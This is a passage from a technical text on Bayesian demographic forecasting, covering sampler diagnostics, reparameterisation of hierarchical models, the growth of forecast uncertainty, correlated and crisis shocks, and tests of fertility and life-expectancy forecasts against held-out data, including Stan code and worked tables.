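A sampler that updates parameters one at a time moves slowly because τ and the country parameters constrain each other. Given the current parameters of 200 countries, τ is known to within about 5%, since the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{2\times200}$ of its value. The sampler can therefore change τ by only about 5% per round. If any τ from 0.01 to 0.2 is consistent with the data, a random walk with steps of this size needs about 3,600 rounds to cross the range.

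Hamiltonian sampling is hard to tune in a hierarchical model because the largest stable step size depends on τ. Betancourt and Girolami (2013), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, give the condition for a stable path as $\epsilon\sqrt\lambda<2$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the curvature. For a country parameter with little data of its own, the curvature is about $1/\tau^2$, so the step must be smaller than $2\tau$. It can be almost 1 when τ is 0.5 but must be below 0.02 when τ is 0.01. A sampler with a single step size is therefore either very slow where τ is large or unstable where τ is small. If it misses the small values of τ, the estimate of τ is too high and the model pools countries too little.

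Writing $\theta_c = m+\tau z_c$ solves this problem when countries have little data. The sampler then works with $z_c$, whose prior standard deviation is 1 whatever the value of τ. Betancourt and Girolami compared the two ways of writing a model with 800 groups, a true spread of 3 and a measurement error of 10. The table shows the seconds each sampler needed to produce the equivalent of one independent draw.

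| Sampler | Group values sampled directly | Standardised deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | 1,220 | 1.44 |
| Gibbs with Metropolis steps | 297 | 1.95 |
| Hamiltonian | 16.2 | 0.029 |

The rewriting made Hamiltonian sampling about 550 times faster, Metropolis about 850 times and Gibbs about 150 times. But the example strongly favours standardised deviations, because the pooling formula gives each group's own figure a weight of only $9/(9+100)$, or 8%.

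When a country has plenty of good data, they determine $\theta_c$ itself. Any change in τ then requires a matching change in $z_c$, and the funnel returns in the new coordinates. It is better to sample $\theta_c$ directly for such countries. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida recommend mixing the two forms if the amount of data differs a lot between groups, as it does between Thailand and Mozambique. Similarly, sampling the shocks `u` suits Nigeria, but the program should sample the true values directly for Switzerland, whose registers are near-perfect.

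### Reading the diagnostics

The main check compares several chains that started from different places. Let $W$ be the average variance within the chains and $B/N$ the variance of the chain means, where $N$ is the number of draws per chain. Then

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac1N B}{W}}.$$

If the chains agree, R-hat is close to 1. For long chains, a value of 1.1 means that the chain means have a standard deviation of about 0.46 posterior standard deviations, and a value of 1.01 means about 0.14. The older cut-off of 1.1 therefore accepts substantial disagreement. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a cut-off of 1.01 and at least four chains. They also ran 1,000 trials in which one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1 every time. Their version,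 which Stan uses, replaces the draws with ranks and also compares the chains' spread, and it detected the problem.

Successive draws are correlated, so 3,000 draws contain less information than 3,000 independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well. It equals the squared ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the simulation error of the mean. In Liu and colleagues' example run, the shock size $\sigma_0$ had a posterior standard deviation of 0.0111 and a simulation error of 0.0020, so its effective sample size was about 30. The effective sample size was about 64 for the carry-over and 148 for Nigerian fertility in 2019. Vehtari and colleagues recommend more than 400. The run was only a demonstration, but its interval for $\sigma_0$ is rough.

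| Diagnostic | Bad value | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Above 1.01 | Run longer. If it stays high, look for chains that have settled on different solutions |
| Effective sample size | Below 400 | Run longer, or rewrite the parameters that mix slowly |
| Effective sample size in the tails | Low, even if the figure for the centre is fine | Run longer before reporting intervals |
| Divergent transitions | Any after warm-up | Raise the acceptance target to 0.95 or 0.99, then rewrite the pooled parameters |
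| Paths that reach the length limit | Many | Raise the limit, or rescale parameters to a size of about 1 |
| Energy diagnostic (E-BFMI) | Below 0.3 | Rewrite the model, because the sampler is not reaching the tails |

A divergent transition is a path on which the numerical error became too large, usually because the steps were too big for a narrow region. Plotting these paths against log τ shows whether they cluster in the neck of the funnel. Betancourt and Girolami also advise rerunning with a smaller step size to see whether the estimates change. Samplers that update one parameter at a time have no equivalent warning, so a chain that never enters the neck can show no sign of a problem.

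Susmann and Alkema's final models had no divergent transitions. The largest R-hat was 1.018 for fertility and 1.022 for contraceptive use, and the smallest effective sample sizes were 504 and 198. Both R-hats are acceptable under the paper's limit of 1.05 but exceed the stricter limit of 1.01, and the contraceptive-use model should run longer.

For Nigeria, Liu and Raftery started the chains with past fertility at the UN's estimates and drew the other starting values from the older model's posterior. This saves time but makes R-hat a weaker check of convergence, since chains that start close together can agree just because none has moved far.

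bayesTFR also has a special rule for past fertility. Liu and colleagues found that it is often impossible to get all 14,200 values to converge, so the package accepts them once 95% have. Some allowance is reasonable, because with so many checks a few will fail by chance. But the rule permits about 710 failures, which is enough to cover all 71 years in ten countries. Failures probably do cluster by country, because neighbouring years are so closely tied. The analyst should list them by country and rerun any country that has more than a few.

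### Testing the fit on simulated data

Even when the diagnostics are good, a programming mistake can make the chains agree on the wrong answer. The test from the last section, which refits the model to series simulated from known values, can also catch such mistakes. With 30 countries and 13 periods, about 312 of the 390 true values should fall inside their 80% intervals.

Simulation-based calibration is a more thorough version of this test. It repeatedly draws parameters from their priors, simulates data from them, refits the model and records where each true parameter ranks among its posterior draws. If the sampler works, all ranks are equally likely. If it fails to explore the neck of the funnel, the true τ will too often be smaller than nearly all the draws. A full world model is too slow to refit hundreds of times, so this test suits a version with perhaps 20 countries.

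In the 1,000 repetitions of Liu and Raftery's Nigerian study, described earlier, the 80% intervals covered 85.9% of the true values and the 95% intervals 95.1%, with a mean absolute error of 0.157 children. Coverage by the 80% intervals ranged from 71.8% in 1975–1980 to 95.2% in 1995–2000, whereas chance explains differences of only 2 or 3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions. The 1975–1980 figure may be low because Nigeria's decline began in about 1980, and the model takes that date from the UN series even when the simulated path peaks at another time. Because few surveys had yet covered 2010–2015, the period that matters most for a forecast, the mean absolute error there was 0.20, double the 0.10 in 2005–2010.

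The study can't reveal a wrong drift curve, because the true paths came from the fitted model. It also can't reveal a biased UN reference or mistakes in the first-stage regressions, because the refits used the same biases and standard deviations that generated the figures. It doesn't test the forecasts either, which need to be checked against later real data.

A forecaster can make the test harder by simulating errors that break the model's assumptions. Suppose one survey supplies five figures for a period of steady fertility, each with a standard deviation of 0.38, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A model that treats the errors as independent gives the average of the five figures a standard deviation of 0.17, but the correct value is 0.29. Its 80% interval would contain the truth only about 54% of the time.

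## Simulating the future and how the uncertainty grows

Once a fit has passed these checks, the forecaster turns its posterior draws into trajectories. For one country and a yearly model, the procedure is:

1. Take one posterior draw. It holds a value for every unknown at once, including the country's curve parameters, the shock size and the true value in the last year of data.
2. Calculate the expected step at that true value, draw a random shock, and add both to get the next year's value.
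3. Repeat step 2 from each new value until the last forecast year, keeping the same curve parameters and shock size throughout.
4. Start again with another draw, and continue until there are a few thousand trajectories.
5. Sort the simulated values for each year and read off the median and, for an 80% interval, the 10th and 90th percentiles.

One more block at the end of the Stan program from the last section carries out steps 1 to 4:

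```stan
generated quantities {
  matrix[C, 18] future;
  for (c in 1:C) {
    real now = x[c, P];
    for (h in 1:18) {
      now += drift(now, exp(theta[1, c]), theta[2, c], theta[3, c])
             + normal_rng(0, sigma);
      future[c, h] = now;
    }
  }
}
```

Stan runs the block once for every kept draw, so four chains of 1,000 draws produce 4,000 trajectories of 18 five-year periods for each country. A full forecast would also have to switch each trajectory to the post-transition model when its decline ends.

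Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the program drew new curve parameters every year, errors in the drift would average out over the path. But a country that declines more slowly than estimated does so every year, so these errors should accumulate. Using the posterior means of the parameters in every trajectory is also a mistake, because the intervals would reflect only the uncertainty from the shocks.

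bayesTFR adds some details. Its yearly model carries part of each shock into the next year, so Liu and colleagues calculate each trajectory's departure from the curve in the last year of data before simulating the first forecast year. Alkema and colleagues redraw any shock that would take a country's TFR below zero or above the level at which its decline began. The upper limit excludes futures in which the decline never gets going, which is a substantive assumption for a country such as Mozambique.

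Estimating the percentiles from a finite number of simulated trajectories adds some error. With 2,000 independent trajectories, the standard error of the 10th percentile is about 4% of the forecast's standard deviation, which is negligible next to the other uncertainties. For the limits of a 95% interval, it is about 6%.

The percentiles of a forecast change smoothly over time, but the indicator itself will fluctuate. To show this, Raftery and colleagues plot one simulated trajectory on top of each forecast, choosing the one whose average distance from the median forecast is typical of all the trajectories.

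### The variance h years ahead

A simple case shows where the width of an interval comes from. Suppose the drift is a constant $g$ that the forecaster doesn't know exactly. The true value $h$ years after the last year of data, $T$, is

$$x_{T+h} = x_T + h\,g + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\varepsilon_{T+i}$$

Let $v_0$ be the posterior standard deviation of the present level $x_T$, and $v_g$ that of the drift. If the level, the drift and the shocks are independent, their variances add. The $h$ shocks contribute $\sigma^2$ each. The drift is the same number every year, so its error is multiplied by $h$ and its variance by $h^2$:

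$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{T+h}) = v_0^2 + h\sigma^2 + h^2v_g^2$$

The next table uses standard deviations of 0.20 for the present level, 0.06 for the yearly shock and 0.02 for the drift.

| Years ahead | Variance from present level | Variance from shocks | Variance from drift | Standard deviation | Same, with the present known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0036 | 0.0004 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
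| 10 | 0.0400 | 0.0360 | 0.0400 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.0400 | 0.1800 | 1.0000 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Measurement error in the present level matters most in short-range forecasts. One year ahead, a model that treats the published value as exact gives an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Fifty years ahead, the same assumption makes the interval less than 2% too narrow.

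Uncertainty about the drift contributes 1% of the forecast variance after one year and 82% after 50. A new survey that halved the uncertainty about the present level would reduce the one-year standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.12 but barely change the 50-year one. Halving the uncertainty about the drift would reduce the 50-year standard deviation from 1.10 to 0.69.

Madagascar's forecast shows the drift's importance. Raftery and colleagues forecast male life expectancy there twice, once with all the data and once without the last two five-year periods. The 80% interval for 2095–2100 was 64.7 to 87.8 years without those periods and 72.6 to 88.5 with them, so ten more years of data narrowed it by almost a third. Only a small part of that narrowing comes from the shorter distance to 2100.

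### When level and drift are correlated

In a real posterior, the present level and the drift are correlated. Suppose surveys pin down a country's fertility in 2000 well but not in 2020. Among the possible histories, those that end at a low level in 2020 must have fallen faster since 2000, so their drift is also more negative. With a correlation $r$ between the two, the variance has another term:

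$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{T+h}) = v_0^2 + h\sigma^2 + h^2v_g^2 + 2h\,r\,v_0v_g$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between the level and the drift, the standard deviations in the table become 0.22, 0.39, 0.69 and 1.19. The simulation includes this correlation automatically because each draw contains a level and its matching drift. A forecaster who drew the two separately from their marginal posteriors would omit the correlation.

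In Burkina Faso, trajectories that start low probably also fall fast. In Liu and colleagues' example run, the 2.5th percentile of the country's fertility fell by 0.72 children between 2020, the last year before the projections, and 2023, while the 97.5th rose by 0.12. The standard deviation rose from 0.66 to 0.87, so the variance grew by 0.32 in three years. Shocks of the size estimated in that run, including the carry-over, would add only about 0.04. Uncertainty about the drift could explain the rest only if the drift's standard deviation were about 0.17 a year, which is more than the average fall of 0.10 a year.

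### How the curve changes a deviation

In the UN models the drift depends on the level, so the effect of a shock can grow or shrink, as the invented country showed earlier. The slope of the curve determines by how much. Let $D(x)=-g(x)$ be the expected fall at level $x$, and compare two trajectories that differ by a small amount $e$ and receive the same shock. A step later, the difference is

$$e - \big[D(x+e)-D(x)\big] \approx e\,\big(1-D'(x)\big)$$

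The deviation is multiplied by one minus the slope of the expected fall, which is above 1 early in a fertility decline and below 1 late in it. For the invented country, the multipliers are:

| TFR | Multiplier per five-year step | A deviation of 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 5.5 | 2.10 | 0.21 |
| 5.0 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 4.0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 3.0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
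| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

A small deviation at a TFR of 6.0 grows about elevenfold over the next five periods, by which time the expected TFR is 4.1. It then shrinks back to roughly its original size over the following five periods. A downward deviation in effect puts a country ahead of schedule, and its lead in time stays about the same, so the gap in fertility is wide while the decline is fast and narrows as the decline slows.

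With fresh shocks added, the variance follows approximately

$$V_{t+1} = \big(1-D'(x_t)\big)^2\,V_t + \sigma^2$$

The formula holds only for small deviations from the median. A trajectory far from the median is on a different part of the curve, where the multiplier is different, so the simulation is more reliable than the formula.

For life expectancy, the multiplier is one plus the slope of the expected gain. On the UN's earlier medium-pace curve, it is about 0.93 per step between life expectancies of 70 and 80, and about 0.99 between 80 and 90. In the higher range, a deviation would still have about nine-tenths of its size after 50 years.

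### Intervals that narrow and intervals that keep widening

Some prediction intervals get narrower over time because of these multipliers. The table gives the widths of 80% intervals published by Alkema and colleagues for fertility, and widths calculated from the limits that Raftery and colleagues published for male life expectancy.

| Country | Indicator | Width in 2045–2050 | Width in 2095–2100 |
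|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | TFR | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| Israel | TFR | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| China | TFR | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| India | TFR | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| United States | TFR | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Italy | TFR | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Madagascar | Life expectancy, years | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Latvia | Life expectancy, years | 8.2 | 13.6 |
| Japan | Life expectancy, years | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In 2045–2050, Mozambique's trajectories lie far apart because some are still in the fast part of the decline and others have almost finished it. By 2095–2100 most have finished the decline, and the post-transition model pulls them towards a long-run level. The interval then runs from 1.32 to 2.41. Italy and the United States were already in the post-transition phase, and their intervals widen slowly towards a fixed width.

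The narrowing depends on that pull, and the 2011 model's single long-run level of 2.1 makes the late intervals too narrow.

Nothing pulls life expectancy towards a fixed level. Its forecast intervals would widen by a factor of 1.5 between the two periods if all the uncertainty came from independent shocks of constant size, and by 2.25 if it all came from an unknown constant drift. The factor is 2.1 for Japan, whose forecast depends mainly on an uncertain long-run gain. It is only 1.3 for Madagascar, where the curve reduces earlier deviations and the shocks shrink as life expectancy rises.

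The intervals can also be lopsided. In Burkina Faso's example forecast for 2100, the median TFR is 1.95 and the 80% interval runs from 1.55 to 3.33, so the upper limit is more than three times as far from the median as the lower one. This is because the fertility decline can take much longer than expected, but fertility can't fall much further once the decline has ended. The UN's half-child variants, at 1.45 and 2.45, don't show this asymmetry because they are equally far from the median.

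### Shocks that countries share

All the intervals so far are for single countries. A regional or world forecast also depends on whether countries' shocks occur together. Suppose $N$ countries of equal size have shocks with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1N+\left(1-\frac1N\right)r\right]$$

With ten countries and a $\sigma$ of 0.10, the average has a standard deviation of 0.032 if the shocks are independent and 0.053 if their correlation $r$ is 0.2. With 50 countries, the figures are 0.014 and 0.046. Independent shocks almost cancel out in a large group, but if shocks are correlated, the standard deviation of the average stays above $\sigma\sqrt r$ no matter how many countries there are.

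The relevant correlation is between the shocks, which can be much lower than the correlation between the indicators themselves. Raftery and colleagues calculated both for eight South Asian countries. Life expectancy rose in all of them, so the correlations between levels were between 0.89 and 0.99. After subtracting the gains expected from the curve, the researchers found that the 28 pairwise correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.34, with an average of 0.04. Most were consistent with zero, but each country had too few five-year changes to rule out a modest positive correlation.

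Whether countries' shocks are correlated matters little for South Asia's regional average, which mostly follows India because India has 75% of the population. If every pair of countries had a correlation of 0.2, the regional standard deviation would be only about 7% larger than with independent shocks.

Shocks to fertility are more strongly related between countries. Fosdick and Raftery (2014), in *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations*, noted that bayesTFR's intervals were about right for single countries but too narrow for regions. They tested the correlation between forecast errors for pairs of countries with at least five periods in common. The correlation was statistically significant for 3.3% of pairs in which both countries had a TFR above 3, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, and for 17.3% of pairs in which both were below 3.

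Many pairs of countries had only a few periods in common, so the researchers predicted each correlation from features of the pair instead of estimating it separately. They used only features that don't change over time, because a predictor such as national income would itself need a forecast. The three features that mattered were a shared border, the same UN region and a common colonizer after 1945. The best-fitting threshold between the low-fertility and high-fertility patterns was a total fertility rate (TFR) of 5.

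| Pair of countries, with no common colonizer | Both TFRs below 5 | At least one above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No border, different regions | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| No border, same region | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Border, different regions | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Border, same region | 0.46 | 0.13 |

These values agree fairly well with earlier work on richer data. Fosdick and Raftery report that Keilman and Pham found an average correlation of 0.33 among 18 European countries.

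To include the correlations, the program draws the shocks for all countries together in each period. If all pairs had the same correlation $r$, it could build each shock from a common part $w$ and a country's own part $u_c$, both standard normal:

$$\varepsilon_c = \sigma_c\left(\sqrt r\,w+\sqrt{1-r}\;u_c\right)$$

Each country's shock still has standard deviation $\sigma_c$, so the national intervals don't change. If correlations differ between pairs of countries, the program needs the whole correlation matrix. A matrix built from pairwise predictions may be invalid because it implies a negative variance for some weighted sum of shocks. Fosdick and Raftery repaired theirs by setting the negative eigenvalues to zero and rescaling, which hardly changed the correlations.

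The next table shows how much the correlations widen the 95% interval for a region's TFR one period ahead, once all its countries have finished their decline.

| Region | Share of women in largest country | Width, independent shocks | Width, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Africa | 26% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Western Asia | 33% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Western Europe | 43% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Southern Asia | 71% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
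| Eastern Asia | 85% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Northern America | 90% | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Correlations between countries widen the forecast intervals most in regions with many countries of similar size. In Eastern Africa they widen the interval only in the distant future, because the estimated correlations are small while fertility is high. In tests on past data, the regional 80% intervals contained 75% of outcomes with the correlations and 68% without them. This is a clear improvement, although the correlations were estimated from data that included the test years.

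To forecast a regional total, a forecaster should first combine the countries' values within each posterior draw, then take percentiles across the resulting regional trajectories. Adding the countries' upper limits instead would assume that every country comes out high at once. Combining values from different draws would discard the uncertainty that countries share through the world distribution.

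The same simulations can show whether countries overtake one another at a plausible rate. Raftery and colleagues found that 4,202 of 12,403 pairs of countries (34%) reversed their order by life expectancy between 1950 and 2005. In their simulations, 24% did so over the next 55 years. A share well above 34% would have suggested that the simulated shocks were too independent or too large.

### Wars, epidemics and other crises

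Male life expectancy in Latvia fell by 3.8 years between 1985–1990 and 1990–1995, as the Soviet Union collapsed. From the 1990–1995 level of 61.9 years, Raftery and colleagues' 80% interval for the next period was 61.1 to 64.4, which implies an expected gain of about 0.85 years and a standard deviation of 1.3. The earlier fall was 3.6 of these standard deviations below the expected gain. Under a normal distribution, a fall at least that large has a probability of about one in 6,000.

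If the shocks have one size everywhere, a few crises like this inflate the estimate of σ for all countries. The intervals are then too wide in ordinary times and still give crises too little probability. Susmann and Alkema (2024), in *Flexibly Modeling Shocks to Demographic and Health Indicators with Bayesian Shrinkage Priors*, added a separate crisis term $\delta$ to the random walk for male life expectancy:

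$$x_{c,t} = x_{c,t-1} + g(x_{c,t-1}) - \delta_{c,t} + \varepsilon_{c,t}$$

The term $\delta$ is subtracted and can't be negative, so it only lowers life expectancy. It has a horseshoe prior like the one for outlying survey figures, so it is close to zero in most periods. The prior gives $\delta$ about a 0.5% chance of exceeding two ordinary standard deviations, and gives a large crisis a 10% chance of lowering life expectancy by more than 20 years.

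The ordinary shocks then had a standard deviation of 0.82 years. The model identified 38 country-periods in 22 countries as crises without any information about wars or famines. The largest were in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Lebanon, North Korea, South Korea and Timor-Leste, and all six match documented events.

With the crisis term, the 80% intervals ten years ahead were 3.11 years wide and contained 75.2% of outcomes. Without it, they were 7.60 years wide and contained 96.7%. Typical errors were about the same. But the model without the crisis term used one shock size at every level of life expectancy. In Raftery and colleagues' model, shocks shrink as life expectancy rises, and its ten-year intervals averaged about 3.8 years wide on an earlier edition of the data. The crisis term therefore improves much more on a constant shock than on the UN's method.

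#### Lasting and temporary losses

For long forecasts, whether a crisis has lasting effects matters more than how severe it is. In the equation above, the next period starts from the lowered level, so the loss persists unless later shocks reverse it. But in Bosnia and Herzegovina, life expectancy had almost returned to its earlier level one period after the crisis. A model for such cases would keep a separate path without crises and subtract $\delta$ only in the period of the crisis.

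Suppose each five-year period has a 1.5% chance of a crisis that costs five years of life expectancy (invented values), and ordinary shocks have a standard deviation of 0.82 years. After 18 periods, the shocks alone give a standard deviation of 3.48 years. Temporary crises raise it to 3.53 years and permanent ones to 4.33. Permanent crises also lower the average forecast by 1.35 years.

In the master's project *Enhanced Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling of Mortality Rates Incorporating Jumps*, Zhu (2024) compared permanent and temporary jumps in a hierarchical random walk for death rates by age. Most of the tests favoured including jumps, and temporary jumps gave the lowest average error. The test data ended in 2020 and included the first year of COVID-19, so they were better suited to jump models than most test data would be.

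Even a good crisis term barely affects an 80% interval in the short run, because an event with a 1.5% chance lies far outside its limits. A forecaster whose readers care about crises should publish the probability of a large fall next to the interval. The model can also forecast on the assumption of no crises, by leaving out $\delta$, or for a country already in crisis.

#### HIV and COVID-19

HIV lowered life expectancy in the worst-affected countries over many years rather than in a single sudden loss, and the recovery depended on treatment, so shocks in consecutive periods had the same sign. Both Raftery and colleagues and Susmann and Alkema excluded the 38 countries with generalized epidemics. When Raftery and colleagues added back 21 countries in which less than 4% of people had HIV, the average error rose from 1.0 to 1.2 years and the 80% intervals still contained 84% of outcomes. The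 model therefore works for mild epidemics. For severe ones it must include information about the epidemic itself, as in the version Godwin and Raftery published in 2017. The United Nations' *WPP2022 Methodology* (2022) describes a separate system of life tables for countries affected by HIV.

COVID-19 was short but hit almost every country at once. *Global age sex specific all cause mortality and life expectancy* estimates that global life expectancy fell by 1.6 years for women and 2.1 for men between 2019 and 2021, with a recovery in 2022 and 2023. Shocks that were independent across countries could not have produced a fall this large. If each country's shock over those two years had a standard deviation of one year, the world average would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 years, and the fall for men was about seven times that. A simulation that includes pandemics needs a jump that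 hits many countries in the same year.

Pandemic years also affect forecasts when they are included in the data used to fit the model. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* added two years of excess deaths and one year of slightly fewer deaths to French male data, which increased the estimated volatility and therefore the uncertainty about future life expectancy. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock* (2021) found that giving 2020 less weight narrowed the intervals and reduced the long-term effect on forecasts, though a clear short-term effect remained. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about whether such a year could happen again.

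*Catastrophe Risk in a Stochastic Multi-Population Mortality Model* (2023) models the catastrophes explicitly instead. It uses data from 1850 to 2021, which contain far more wars and epidemics than a series starting in 1950, and simulates new mortality shocks up to 2080. Its intervals are wider than those of the Dutch Actuarial Association's 2020 model. By contrast, Susmann and Alkema's crisis term narrowed their intervals, because their comparison model had already spread the effect of past crises over all countries and years.

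The UN has accounted separately for deaths from conflicts, disasters and epidemics since its 2022 edition. This keeps a crisis from distorting the estimated trend, but the forecast still needs a separate assumption about future crises.

### Errors in the form of the model

Every trajectory follows the same equations, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that those equations are wrong. If the fitted curve has the wrong shape and its drift is off by 0.01 children a year, the forecast will be off by 0.25 children after 25 years and 0.50 after 50. More data of the same kind may not reveal the error.

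Forecasts for Europe show how large the omission might be. The Uncertain Population of Europe project set its intervals using statistical agencies' past errors, which included the effects of every wrong assumption behind their forecasts. Its 80% intervals for fertility averaged about 1.7 children wide, compared with about 0.6 for Alkema and colleagues' model. They reply that the agencies had badly underestimated how fast fertility would fall, and that their own method would have made smaller errors. This is probably true, but they built the method after seeing that decline, so its intervals may still be too narrow for the next surprise.

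Raftery and colleagues forecast that life expectancy for men in the United States would be 84.5 years in 2050, with an 80% interval of 82.2 to 86.4. Official government forecasts at the time were 80 to 81 years, below the interval. S. Jay Olshansky and others had forecast 83 to 86 years in their two main scenarios, but 78 to 113 in more extreme ones. A model that learns only from past gains will give almost no probability to the upper end of that range, whatever the prospects for slowing ageing.

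A forecaster can include some of this uncertainty by combining models. If each model has a probability, the total variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their forecasts. Suppose two equally credible models forecast a TFR of 1.6 and 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined forecast is 1.8 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}=0.28$, 41% more than either model gives alone. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* (2021) weights each mortality model by how well it predicts later years that it wasn't fitted to. Such weights can favour a model that happened to suit the test period, and they can't help if all the models share the same mistake.

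Forecast intervals sometimes omit the uncertainty in an entire component. According to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024), the 2024 edition was the first to apply a probabilistic model to net international migration for all countries. Earlier editions' population intervals included uncertainty about births and deaths but were not based on a comparable model for migration, which can matter more than either in a small country with open borders.

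## Testing the forecasts against held-out data

Forecasters also test the model on past data, because the fitting diagnostics and the simulated-data study can't show that its equations are wrong. They fit the model to data up to, say, 2005, forecast the following years, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Hiding everything after a cutoff

1. Choose a cutoff year and delete every figure that nobody had at that date.
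2. Estimate everything again from the remaining data, including the bias and standard deviation of each source.
3. Simulate trajectories from the cutoff and record the median and the intervals for each later period.
4. Compare these with the outcomes.
5. Repeat from several other cutoffs.

The first step has to remove all data that were unavailable at the cutoff date, including later estimates for earlier years. Liu and Raftery set a cutoff of 2005 and forecast fertility for 201 countries in 2005–2010 and 2010–2015. If a survey ended in 2008 and supplied estimates for every year since 1988, they deleted all of them, including those for the 1990s, because nobody had them in 2005.

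They also used the 2008 edition of the UN estimates, rather than the 2015 one, as the reference for the source biases. The 2008 edition put Nigeria's TFR in 2000–2005 at 5.67, and the 2015 edition at 6.05. With the later figure, the test forecast would have started from a level that nobody knew at the time. Even the 2008 edition came out three years after the cutoff, so an edition from 2005 or earlier would make a stricter test.

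A forecaster's choices can also bring later information into a test. Raftery and colleagues left countries with generalized HIV epidemics out of their test, which started in 1995, when a forecaster could not have known exactly which countries to leave out. The floor under the yearly shock in bayesTFR came from looking at recent Nigerian forecasts, so a test starting in 2005 that keeps the floor also uses a little hindsight.

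Hiding randomly chosen figures is a fair test of how well a model fills gaps in the past, but that is much easier than forecasting. If the hidden year is 2003, the model still has the figures for 2002 and 2004. With independent yearly shocks of 0.06 and exact neighbouring values, the hidden value has a standard deviation of $0.06/\sqrt2=0.042$. Ten years after a cutoff, the shocks alone give a standard deviation of $0.06\times\sqrt{10}=0.19$, more than four times as much. The drift hardly matters between two known neighbours, so a model with a badly wrong drift curve could pass. If one survey supplied both the hidden figure and its neighbours, they also share that survey's errors, which makes the hidden figure easier to predict.

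Results from a single cutoff can mislead. *Multi-dimensional Mortality* (Clark, 2026) forecasts life expectancy up to 15 years ahead from six cutoffs, using the Human Mortality Database, which covers about 50 populations with good death records. The errors are in years, and a positive average error means the forecasts were too high.

| Cutoff | Average error | Mean absolute error | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
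| 1960 | +0.18 | 1.34 | 194 |
| 1970 | +1.69 | 1.91 | 251 |
| 1980 | +1.88 | 1.94 | 312 |
| 1990 | −0.16 | 1.38 | 483 |
| 2000 | −0.96 | 1.31 | 443 |
| 2010 | +0.53 | 0.73 | 251 |
| All | +0.35 | 1.44 | 1,934 |

Testing only from 2010 would have made the method look more than twice as accurate as testing only from 1980. The overall average error of 0.35 is small only because forecasts from some cutoffs were too high and those from others were too low.

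The training data can either grow with each cutoff or cover a fixed number of recent years. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) does both for economic series. Letting the data grow matches how forecasters work. A fixed window keeps the amount of data constant, so later cutoffs don't look better just because the model had more data. For the yearly version of bayesTFR, each cutoff requires another run of several days, which limits most tests to a handful of cutoffs.

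### What to compare the forecasts with

Since nobody observes the true value, the forecaster has to compare the forecast with something else. One option is a new survey figure, which contains measurement error. If the survey has bias $\delta$ and standard deviation $s$, the forecast for its figure is centred $\delta$ away from the forecast for the true value, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{T+h}) = \mathrm{Var}(x_{T+h}) + s^2$$

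Suppose the forecast of the true value has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the survey has an $s$ of 0.38, the value for direct DHS estimates in Nigeria. The forecast of the survey figure then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.20^2+0.38^2}=0.43$. An 80% interval that left out the survey error would be ±0.26 and would contain only about 45% of unbiased survey figures, even if the forecasts of the true value were perfectly calibrated.

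Survey noise also weakens the test. If the true forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.20, the 80% intervals would contain only 61% of exact outcomes. With the correct allowance for survey error, they would contain 74% of survey figures, so the excess spread would be harder to detect.

The other option is a later official estimate. It combines many sources and is usually more accurate than any one survey, but official estimates change. In the version of their paper published in 2020, the researchers scored one set of forecasts for 2005–2010 against five successive UN editions. The table gives the share of countries whose estimates fell inside the 80% intervals.

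| UN edition used as the outcome | Without the error layer | With the error layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 92.9% | 88.0% |
| 2010 | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| 2012 | 62.9% | 79.1% |
| 2015 | 61.3% | 77.7% |
| 2017 | 62.4% | 78.1% |

When scored against the 2008 edition, the intervals from the model without the measurement-error layer seem too wide. This is because the model was fitted to that edition's estimates of the past, and the edition's figures for 2005–2010 largely continued the same series. Once more surveys had come in, the same intervals were far too narrow. The results change little from the 2012 edition on, so a forecaster should wait several years before scoring a forecast, or score it against more than one edition.

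Alkema and colleagues treat the UN estimates as exact and describe their model's output as valid forecasts of future UN estimates, which may differ from true fertility. The UN now uses Bayesian models to estimate past fertility, so testing bayesTFR against a recent edition of those estimates partly compares it with related models. This problem is easiest to avoid in countries with nearly complete birth registration.

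### The measures, with a small example

The table shows invented fertility forecasts for five countries. Each forecast is a normal distribution.

| Country | Median | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Outcome | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.74 to 2.26 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
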